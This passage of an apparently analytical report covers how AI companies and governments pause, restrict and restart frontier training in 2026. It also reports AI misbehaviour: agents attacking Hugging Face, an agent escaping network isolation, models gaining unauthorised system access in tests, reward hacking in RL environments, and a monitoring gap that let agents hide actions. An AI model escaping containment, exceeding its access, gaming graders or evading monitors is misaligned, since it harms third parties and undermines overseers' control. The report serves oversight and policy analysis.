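The rule also changes who loses from delay. When work continues by default, a slow investigation benefits anyone who wants the work to continue. Stopping work by default gives researchers a reason to keep good records and answer alerts quickly. It also gives them a reason to call an alert false too readily, and they are among the people who decide. OpenAI names nobody in its announcement to settle a disagreement between the three teams, though the wording implies that they should pause if they disagree.

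Anthropic has a classifier, an automated filter, that blocks flagged activity first and then alerts a person. The activity stays blocked while the reviewer decides, so a late review delays only legitimate work. But every false alarm interrupts someone, including the 60 in the example that OpenAI's staff would have dismissed before pausing anything. Blocking first therefore suits a single request or command, which is easy to repeat, better than it suits a large training run.

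A default rule also fails if nobody responds to an alert. In September OpenAI published guidelines under which training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If an alert takes the full 30 minutes to arrive and staff use their full 30 minutes, the stop accounts for about 1 percent of the total delay. OpenAI can now save much more time by detecting trouble sooner, or by letting machines make more of the decisions, than by speeding up the stop.

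### What stock exchanges learned about automatic halts

After the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which automatically halt all trading when prices fall too far. The current version measures how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes |
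| 20% | The rest of the day |

The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. Nobody at an exchange has to judge whether a fall is serious or can be lobbied to let trading go on. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7 percent limit halted trading on four days, but the market never reached the 13 percent limit. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the halts calmed traders, since nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

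China introduced its own circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it hit them again and closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

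Traders knew that they could not sell once trading stopped, so as prices neared a limit they rushed to sell first and pushed prices to the limit, which is called the magnet effect. China's limits were especially vulnerable to it because they were only 2 percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the short halt, everyone could see that the market might soon close for the day, and on 7 January it did so within a couple of minutes. The regulator said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the fall, since investors already had other reasons to sell, but that it was doing more harm than good.

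The United States had a milder version of this problem. On 27 October 1997, trading resumed after a first halt and prices fell to the second limit in less than half an hour. The exchanges then set their limits much further apart.

People may also rush to act before an AI company imposes limits they can see coming. Researchers who expect a pause might hurry their largest jobs through, and customers who expect access limits might use a model as heavily as they can beforehand. Wide gaps between successive measures weaken this incentive, because a mild measure is then not a sign that a drastic one is about to follow. Mild measures should also burden the people they affect as little as possible, so that those people gain less by acting early.

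The comparison is limited because AI companies have few measurements as good as a stock index, which is public, exact and available every second. A circuit breaker also stops all traders at once, while a company that pauses under its own rule stops only itself.

### Who can order a measure inside a company

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders who can order an expensive safeguard are therefore also responsible for the company's products and income.

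The September guidelines divide authority differently for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, which is a comprehensive argument about the risks, backed by evidence. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the process. The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond.

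The safety case next goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan for pausing all affected runs. The company was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

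Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than to start one. Suppose that each of three reviewers notices a serious flaw half the time and wrongly objects to one sound run in ten. If they judge independently and any one of them can veto, they stop 87.5 percent of flawed runs and 27 percent of sound ones. If stopping a run required a majority, they would stop 50 percent of flawed runs and 3 percent of sound ones. In practice, the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they will often overlook the same flaws. This brings the veto's results closer to those of a single reviewer, which is a good reason to have someone other than the reviewers write the dissent.

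OpenAI lets more people order mild measures than drastic ones. Several teams can pause a single activity, any one of a few senior reviewers can stop a training run, and the company's leaders decide on the safeguards for a release. This is sensible for graduated responses, because pausing one test by mistake does little harm.

A company's conflict of interest grows with how much it stands to lose from a measure. In August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected share offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and either could have lost by delaying a model. OpenAI slowed down anyway. Anthropic said then that its most capable models did not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic's models were safer or Anthropic was just more lenient in judging them.

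OpenAI rewards caution to some extent by making the leader responsible for a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and by counting this in their performance review. This accountability may also tempt leaders to play incidents down, so the guidelines also give the board's safety committee access to the safety cases and give auditors enough access to check them.

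Other changes have made responsibility harder to trace. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that a named team used to make the judgement, and that regulators and staff could hold that team to account. Senior people in the teams that release the products now make it, and OpenAI has not said who they are. The article acknowledges that someone at OpenAI did hold Astra back in August. But an outsider who wants to know why the company did not hold back the next model does not know whom to ask.

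### The case for evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff.

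The main advantage of embedded evaluators over ordinary auditors is timing. Someone who tests a finished model before release learns little about what went wrong in training. The three investigators who went to OpenAI after the July attack arrived after the damage and had only six days. An evaluator who had been there since the spring could have read about the stray messages in May and asked whether the security leadership knew. Evaluators whose pay does not depend on the company's next release also have less reason to explain a warning away. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

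The evaluators Amodei describes check, assess and report, but cannot order a pause. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for agencies that can give banks orders. Evaluators need a public authority to turn to if an AI company ignores their report. Working closely with a company also has risks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis and found its staff too deferential to the banks. A company that has invited evaluators voluntarily can also send them away. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would prevent this.

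### Reporting deadlines and state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it sets reporting deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, but its reporting deadline is 72 hours and its penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares these laws with the EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

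These deadlines are slow compared with the July attack. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to them on 20 July. If the attack had qualified under each set of rules and the clock had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under New York's deadline, 25 July under the EU's five-day deadline and 4 August under California's ordinary one. Even a one-hour deadline would not have shortened the nine days before OpenAI made the connection.

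The July attack might not have triggered a duty to report at all. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require a report only after confirmed harm. In California, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. A developer can detect the theft but usually cannot see what the thief does with the weights. They find only one trigger in SB 53 that needs no proven harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Because the July attack injured nobody, a duty to report it would probably have depended on that trigger.

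They also found that SB 53 has no provision for adding up related incidents. EU financial rules require banks to assess computer failures together if they share a root cause. An AI developer with a similar duty might have had to report a series of small containment failures before any one of them became serious.

Neither state law lets officials order a company to restrict a model or stop training it. SB 53 can still lead to either step indirectly, because a developer that promises in its framework to hold back a dangerous model and then releases it can face a penalty. But this gives companies an incentive to promise little, and a penalty of $1 million is small compared with what a large developer loses in a two-week pause.

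### The European Union's ladder

The EU comes closer to having a full ladder of responses for released models. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission can then demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and ask the provider to reduce the risk. Its strongest measures are to have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

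The panel's alert lets outside experts start the process without waiting for a company to report on itself. But the alert does not oblige the Commission to act, so every step still depends on officials' judgement. The burden of proof also lies mostly with the Commission, because its evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern before it can require measures against a systemic risk. That standard is much more demanding than "cannot rule out", and it would be difficult to meet during an incident that lasts a few days.

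These powers concern models on the European market and include no general power to halt training. They would have been of little use against agents running in a test inside OpenAI.

### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and warn people, then respond and rescue those affected, and finally rebuild. In February 2025 the government listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

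The guidelines are advice, but China has a binding rule that applies earlier. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Deployment is in effect on hold by default until the provider shows that the model is acceptable. The assessment mainly covers content, discrimination and reliability, so a model could pass it and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

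Chinese regulators have also restricted a system that was already in use. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon limited its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. They could tell the organisations under their control to stop running the software, even though they could not recall it.

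Zhang and colleagues find that the Chinese system is weakest before release, because no rule requires developers to test for catastrophic abilities or to say what they will do if they find them. They recommend making both compulsory. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on further development or release. Only three of the thirteen Chinese developers in a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite had published the results of any risk evaluations.

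### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The US government works mainly through agreements with companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to discuss regulating frontier models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The meeting covered a voluntary framework under which a company can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026).

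A month of testing can work as a short deployment hold if the company waits for the results. But Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating models. Outsiders therefore cannot check which results, if any, would lead officials to ask for a longer delay. They also cannot tell whether a model passed or officials decided to overlook its results. Secrecy has some justification, since a published threshold for hacking ability might tell attackers what to look for.

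On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the agreement into binding rules. Amodei writes that the accord supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

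The accord could make warnings harder to hide, because auditors and directors would learn of them as well as managers, but it gives no one outside the company the power to act on them. No general federal law lets an agency order a company to hold back a model, although the Senate bill under negotiation in September would create such a power. For now, federal officials who want a model held back depend largely on the company's consent. Companies may hesitate to refuse a government that is also a customer, but they can still refuse, so requests are a weak basis for the more severe steps in a graduated response.

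| Public power | Position in December 2026 | Rungs it reaches | Rungs it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Reporting; penalties for breaking the developer's own framework | Any direct order to test, restrict, hold or halt |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | As in California, with a 72-hour deadline | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Reporting, testing, added safeguards, restriction, withdrawal and recall | Training halts; probably models used only for internal research |
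| China's rules | Assessment before release is binding; emergency guidelines are not | Deployment hold, monitoring, limits on use | Compulsory tests for catastrophic abilities; training halts tied to them |
| US testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Testing, and a short hold if the company agrees | Compulsory holds, withdrawal, training halts |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Any measure that officials can impose |

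The fewest rules apply where the July attack took place, inside a company before release. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) concludes that the capacity to respond to AI incidents exists "on paper only" and that means of enforcement are largely absent. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more active role for governments. Companies would define in advance what counts as an incident and notify the government of any incident within 24 hours, so that it can coordinate containment. The proposal is modeled on US rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Notifying the government would bring in people with the authority to warn other potential victims, but they would also need technical skill to be useful on the first day.

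### When an incident needs an international response

An AI agent can attack computers in several countries within minutes, and stolen weights can cross a border just as quickly. In April 2026 a group of researchers proposed criteria for deciding which incidents need a response from more than one government. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain them as a series of eight checks that end in a decision to escalate the incident, alert other governments or take no international action.

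The first two checks exclude incidents that AI did not help cause and those outside the scheme's scope, such as military uses. The third covers events so dangerous that governments should escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

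For everything else, the fourth check is whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case governments should assess them together. The fifth grades the harm on a five-level scale. The next two are whether containment needs several countries and whether permanent damage in one country will affect others. The last covers near misses, which can still justify an alert if they reveal a weakness that other developers may share.

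Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI. Two led to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well on slow, widespread harm. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Gomez and colleagues put at around 500,000 people. Because some harm of this kind is always occurring in many countries, authorities that escalated whenever it occurred would never stop escalating. Gomez and colleagues propose that authorities agree on a normal rate and escalate when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with losses from fraud.

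This test shows where the definitions are vague, but not how many false alarms or misses the criteria would produce. The researchers chose the incidents themselves and had no independent answer to compare theirs with. It is also unclear how the criteria would have handled the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had lost control of its agents, governments should have escalated immediately. If the agents had escaped a test that OpenAI could still stop, the attack might have been a near miss that called for an alert. Among their ten incidents, the researchers classified a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent as an alert.

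Governments can settle such questions beforehand without a treaty. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, suggests that they agree on red lines for specific kinds of crisis, and that crossing one would activate a prepared procedure. For example, a sign that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could lead governments to share reports of the threat. These agreements would be easier to negotiate than general rules for AI, because each government would commit only to a procedure for a situation it already fears.

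In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline means officials don't have to find the right person to call during a crisis. They must still decide which incidents to report, and each government has reasons to keep quiet about an accident at one of its own leading companies. A short list of events that both sides have promised to report would make silence harder to justify. Even then, neither government can report what the company involved has not yet understood. In July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

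## Lifting a measure: restart conditions, expiry dates and rollback

A company that pauses a training run must also decide what would let the run restart. If it sets those conditions at the outset, its staff know what to work on during the pause, and outsiders can hold the company to them. If it waits, it has to decide while its hardware sits idle and rivals move ahead, when weak evidence can start to look sufficient.

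### Four ways down

A company can lift a measure when new evidence shows that the danger is not there. This is the clearest reason to lift it but often the hardest to establish, because a paused model has no opportunity to misbehave. Three weeks without an incident while the model is switched off are not evidence that it is safe. The company has to gather that evidence through new tests or small, closely monitored runs.

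Such runs build up evidence slowly. If a company completes *n* similar, independent runs without an escape, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true escape rate is below 3/*n*, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no escapes would be less than 5 percent. After 300 runs without an escape, the rate could still be 1 percent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that evaluators run hacking tests many thousands of times, and at a rate of 1 percent, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 escapes.

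A company can also lift a measure because new safeguards make the danger tolerable, even if nobody has learned anything new about the model. In the invented example used earlier to set thresholds, a deployment hold is better than access limits when the probability of danger is above 3.3 percent, because the hold costs 100 units more and prevents another 30 percent of a loss of 10,000 units. If better filters and monitoring halve the loss, the threshold rises to 6.7 percent, and a model with a 3.9 percent chance of being dangerous moves from a hold to access limits. That decision depends on the company's estimate of how well the safeguards work, so the company should test them as hard as it tested the model.

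An expiry date ends a measure on a set day unless somebody renews it, so people who want to keep the precaution have to make the case for it again. Without a date, the people who want to lift it have to make the case. Expiry dates suit measures taken on thin evidence, which might otherwise stay in place after the reason for them has gone. They are riskier for grave dangers, because a measure can lapse while the danger remains if the responsible people are busy or the evidence comes late. A safer version requires a decision by the date but keeps the measure in place until someone signs a document to end it.

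The fourth way to lift a measure is to resume work in steps, starting with the work that could do the least harm. OpenAI did this after the July attack, when it went through its research workloads one at a time. Each step tests the safeguards before more depends on them. But a long series of small approvals can add up to a full restart that nobody would have approved all at once, so someone should periodically review everything restarted so far.

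### Why the threshold for lifting should be lower

Test scores vary by chance. Suppose a company tests a model every week, and the scores vary around a true score of 50 with a standard deviation of 2 points. The company restricts the model whenever it scores above 50 and lifts the restriction whenever it scores below. Each week then has an even chance of reversing the previous week's decision, so the company reverses its decision about 26 times a year even though the model hasn't changed.

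Thermostats avoid this problem by using two thresholds. The company could do the same, imposing the restriction when the score rises above 50 and lifting it only when the score falls below 46. A score that low occurs by chance about once in 44 weeks, so the company would impose or lift the restriction only about twice a year. Or it could keep the single threshold but require four low scores in a row before lifting the restriction, which would mean about three changes a year.

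A gap between the thresholds makes restrictions steadier but keeps them in place longer. With thresholds of 50 and 46, this borderline model is under restriction about 96 percent of the time, compared with half the time under the single threshold. If the model is harmless, most of that restriction is unnecessary. A wide gap is therefore easier to justify for a mild measure, such as extra monitoring, than for a training halt.

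Changing a measure can also be expensive. Suppose that each move between access limits and a hold costs 15 units, for rechecking safeguards and warning customers. The hold still costs 100 units more than access limits and saves 3,000 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of danger. Stepping up to the hold is worthwhile only if 3,000 × *p* is more than 115, so *p* must be above 3.8 percent. Stepping down is worthwhile only if 3,000 × *p* is less than 85, so *p* must be below 2.8 percent. Between those two probabilities, the company should keep whichever measure it already has.

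Among models close to a threshold, those that cross it tend to be the ones that scored high by chance, so their next scores will usually be a little lower even if the models haven't changed. A company that treats a small drop after an alarm as evidence of lower risk will lift its measures too early.

A company can also set the lower threshold so low that no evidence could meet it, for example by halting training until it can rule out the danger. The United States used a warning scale with much the same fault for nine years.

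### The Homeland Security colour scale

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of September 11, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. The levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The scale started at yellow. The Department of Homeland Security soon took it over and never lowered it to blue or green.

The upper part of the scale worked better. Between September 2002 and January 2004 the government raised the whole country to orange five times, and each time it returned to yellow after between ten days and a month. Under orange, cities paid police overtime and posted guards at bridges and power stations, so mayors and governors had a financial reason to press for an end to it. Yellow required little of anyone. An official who lowered it to blue would have taken the blame for any attack that followed,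 while nobody was likely to lose a job for leaving it at yellow. The government raised air travel to orange in August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot against transatlantic flights, and kept it there until the scale ended, by which time the extra checks had become routine.

In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with alerts about particular threats. Each alert expires on a set date unless the department extends it. The department also set a demanding standard for issuing alerts, requiring a credible threat, and it issued none in more than four years. In December 2015 it added a milder notice, the bulletin, for more general dangers. Bulletins expire too, but the department kept issuing new ones, so a bulletin was in force for much of the next eight years.

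People can thus still renew a warning out of caution when it has an expiry date, but every few months they must write down why it should continue, which nobody had to do for the yellow warning. In AI, too, the least burdensome precautions are the most likely to stay in place. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the extra protections it gave Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and later made them standard. Keeping a protection is a mistake only if the danger has passed, and the danger addressed by a filter on questions about biological weapons probably remains.

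### Seven measures in one year

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI imposed and lifted enough restrictions on their own work to allow a comparison. The restrictions went by different names, including pauses, freezes, delays and a rollback.

| Measure in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | How long | Condition for resuming | What stayed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: rollback | Three days of RL discarded | The same run, from an earlier copy | Three days of training lost | Changes to the faulty practice tasks | The faulty versions of those tasks |
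| Anthropic, April: freeze | Changes to RL practice tasks | Testing and repair of the tasks | About a month | New certification for each repaired task | Tasks not yet repaired |
| OpenAI, August: RL pause | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training | Two weeks; until 28 August for a large run | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment | Some smaller experimental runs |
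| Anthropic, August: RL pause | Higher-risk practice tasks | Other RL | Several weeks | A filter that blocks escape attempts, or a manual review | Some high-risk tasks |
| OpenAI, September: wider pause | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Work with less capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attack tests | Internet access during training |
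| Anthropic, November: pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next model | Other research | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Not yet lifted |
| Anthropic, November: waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Other uses of the model | 14 days per model | None; it ends by date | Nothing |

### The rollback in February and the freeze in April

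In RL, a model practises in environments, each a task paired with a program that grades the result. A flawed environment can reward cheating. In February, Anthropic saw signs of this in the RL run for Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

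Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before the unwanted habits appeared, changed the environments that had taught them, and resumed training from there. Unlike a pause, rollback removes such habits, but only if the developer has a clean copy and notices the problem early. Anthropic did not notice a tendency to cheat in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training, when going back would have meant discarding far more work.

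By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April the company froze all changes to the environments it used in production and rebuilt the software behind them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, including rewards for cheating and tasks that did not work. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

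Anthropic later tested the effect of such environments by deliberately training a model on 80 real ones in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment exaggerates the effect, because a normal training run mixes bad environments with many good ones, but it supports removing each bad environment until someone has repaired it.

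The certificates depended on the reviewers' judgment. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. Dismissing a warning also lifts a measure, and a busy reviewer can do it in a moment. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, stopped developing most new features, and gave each team exit criteria to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. Separate criteria let faster teams return without waiting for the slowest, but they also give every team a reason to declare itself finished.

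### The August pauses

OpenAI paused RL on its latest models for two weeks in August because of the July attack and early signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. During the pause, it hardened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its largest planned run would have to wait for more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

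Ten days later, OpenAI restarted a large run that it had paused. It said that new safety and security requirements were by then in place, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The large run could return before these because each workload had to move separately to the new, more isolated environments, and a company has good reason to move its most important run early.

Both announcements describe the kinds of evidence OpenAI wanted, but neither specifies what result would have been good enough. So an outsider cannot tell whether the small runs produced convincing evidence of alignment in those ten days or OpenAI decided the security work was enough. Astra had done well in tests of its behaviour, but the large run was for future versions, which might behave differently.

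Anthropic's August pause began after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic stopped all hacking tests of unreleased models, including those run by partners, and paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments.

The conditions for resuming were based fairly directly on what had gone wrong. Anthropic brought back most of the risky environments once it had a classifier that could recognise a model probing the limits of its environment. It adapted the classifier for training so that the model would not learn to evade it. Some environments had to wait for a person to inspect them, and others for a better classifier. Outside testers could start again once they agreed to practices such as isolating the test systems,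 checking that isolation before every evaluation, and confirming that each task was solvable.

On 19 August Axios reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk environments for several weeks, so its pause had very probably begun before the 19th. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic regarded its pause as narrower than OpenAI's, but someone following the news in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped any training.

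### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI had meant the agent to use only a stored copy of the web. The company stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that the gap was closed and to run further attack tests on the system.

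This pause had the clearest restart conditions of the year's pauses, and OpenAI published them while it was still in force. It covered more work than the August pause but was shorter. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. One flaw was in a data compression tool that many other organisations use, and its maintainers have since released a corrected version.

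The attack tests found new flaws, which is somewhat reassuring because it means the testers made a real effort. But finding several flaws also suggests that there are more. A stricter condition would have been to repeat the tests until a full round found nothing serious. That might have taken much longer than eleven days, and with attackers as capable as these agents it might never have happened.

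KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed both RL and the internal use of its most advanced models. But its frontier models may no longer go online during training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This lasting restriction is better justified than the yellow alert was, because it closes the route by which the trouble arose. Training also loses fairly little, since a model can practise searching on stored pages.

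The September failure reflects badly on the August restart. OpenAI had been strengthening isolation from the internet in August, among other controls, yet 23 days after the large run resumed, an agent in training was online. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI explained. A company can meet its own restart conditions in good faith and still be wrong, because the conditions cover only the failures that someone has thought of. This is a strong argument for resuming in steps and for keeping the means to stop again immediately, which OpenAI had and used in September.

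### The November package

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it has not made satisfactory progress by January.

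The delay freed staff for security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A count of repairs is a poor restart condition, because it doesn't show how serious the problems were or how many remain. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures can keep up with development.

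In January, Anthropic will decide whether to end the delay, which it will do only if it is satisfied. The other new measure expires automatically. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. This is an experiment, and the company may lengthen the period. Amodei would like the law to require at least 60 to 90 days at first and to let a public agency extend that period.

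A fixed wait is easy to check and hard to argue away, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on what the model can do. But it does more than delay the company only if the company learns something during it, and 14 days is short for that. Under a 14-day rule, Astra could have started helping to build its successor before OpenAI finished the three weeks of tests that led it to rate the model Critical. A simple improvement would be to end the wait on day 14 or when the main safety tests are complete, whichever is later.

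Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait too short to be worth much and thinks that Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants a much longer wait but sees some value in practising the technique. A company that has run several short waits will know which teams need exceptions and how people try to get around the rule, and it can use that knowledge if it ever needs a long one.

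### Who judges that a condition has been met

The companies have shown that they can stop part of their training and restart it within weeks. That answers one common worry, that pauses would be impossible to begin or to end. But these pauses were all partial, and the longest completed one lasted about a month. Nobody has yet tried to restart after a halt of all frontier training, when staff might have left.

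Each completed pause in the table ended with a repair or a new safeguard. Most of these pauses followed real faults, and no measure was lifted because the warning had proved false, so that way of ending one remains untested. A company that paused over an ambiguous test score would have nothing obvious to repair. To restart, it would need either better evidence or an expiry date, and these pauses offer little guidance on how much evidence would be enough.

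In every case, the company that wanted to resume also set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met it. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how anyone could rule out that Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a deception. The prospect of exposure gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a company that sincerely judges its own work too kindly.

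Outsiders have had little chance to check OpenAI's October restart, which the company explained on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. In the same week, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that they had not verified this. A patch that no outsider has tested is a weak basis for lifting a measure, especially one that depends on monitoring. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could do such checks before pretraining starts in January.

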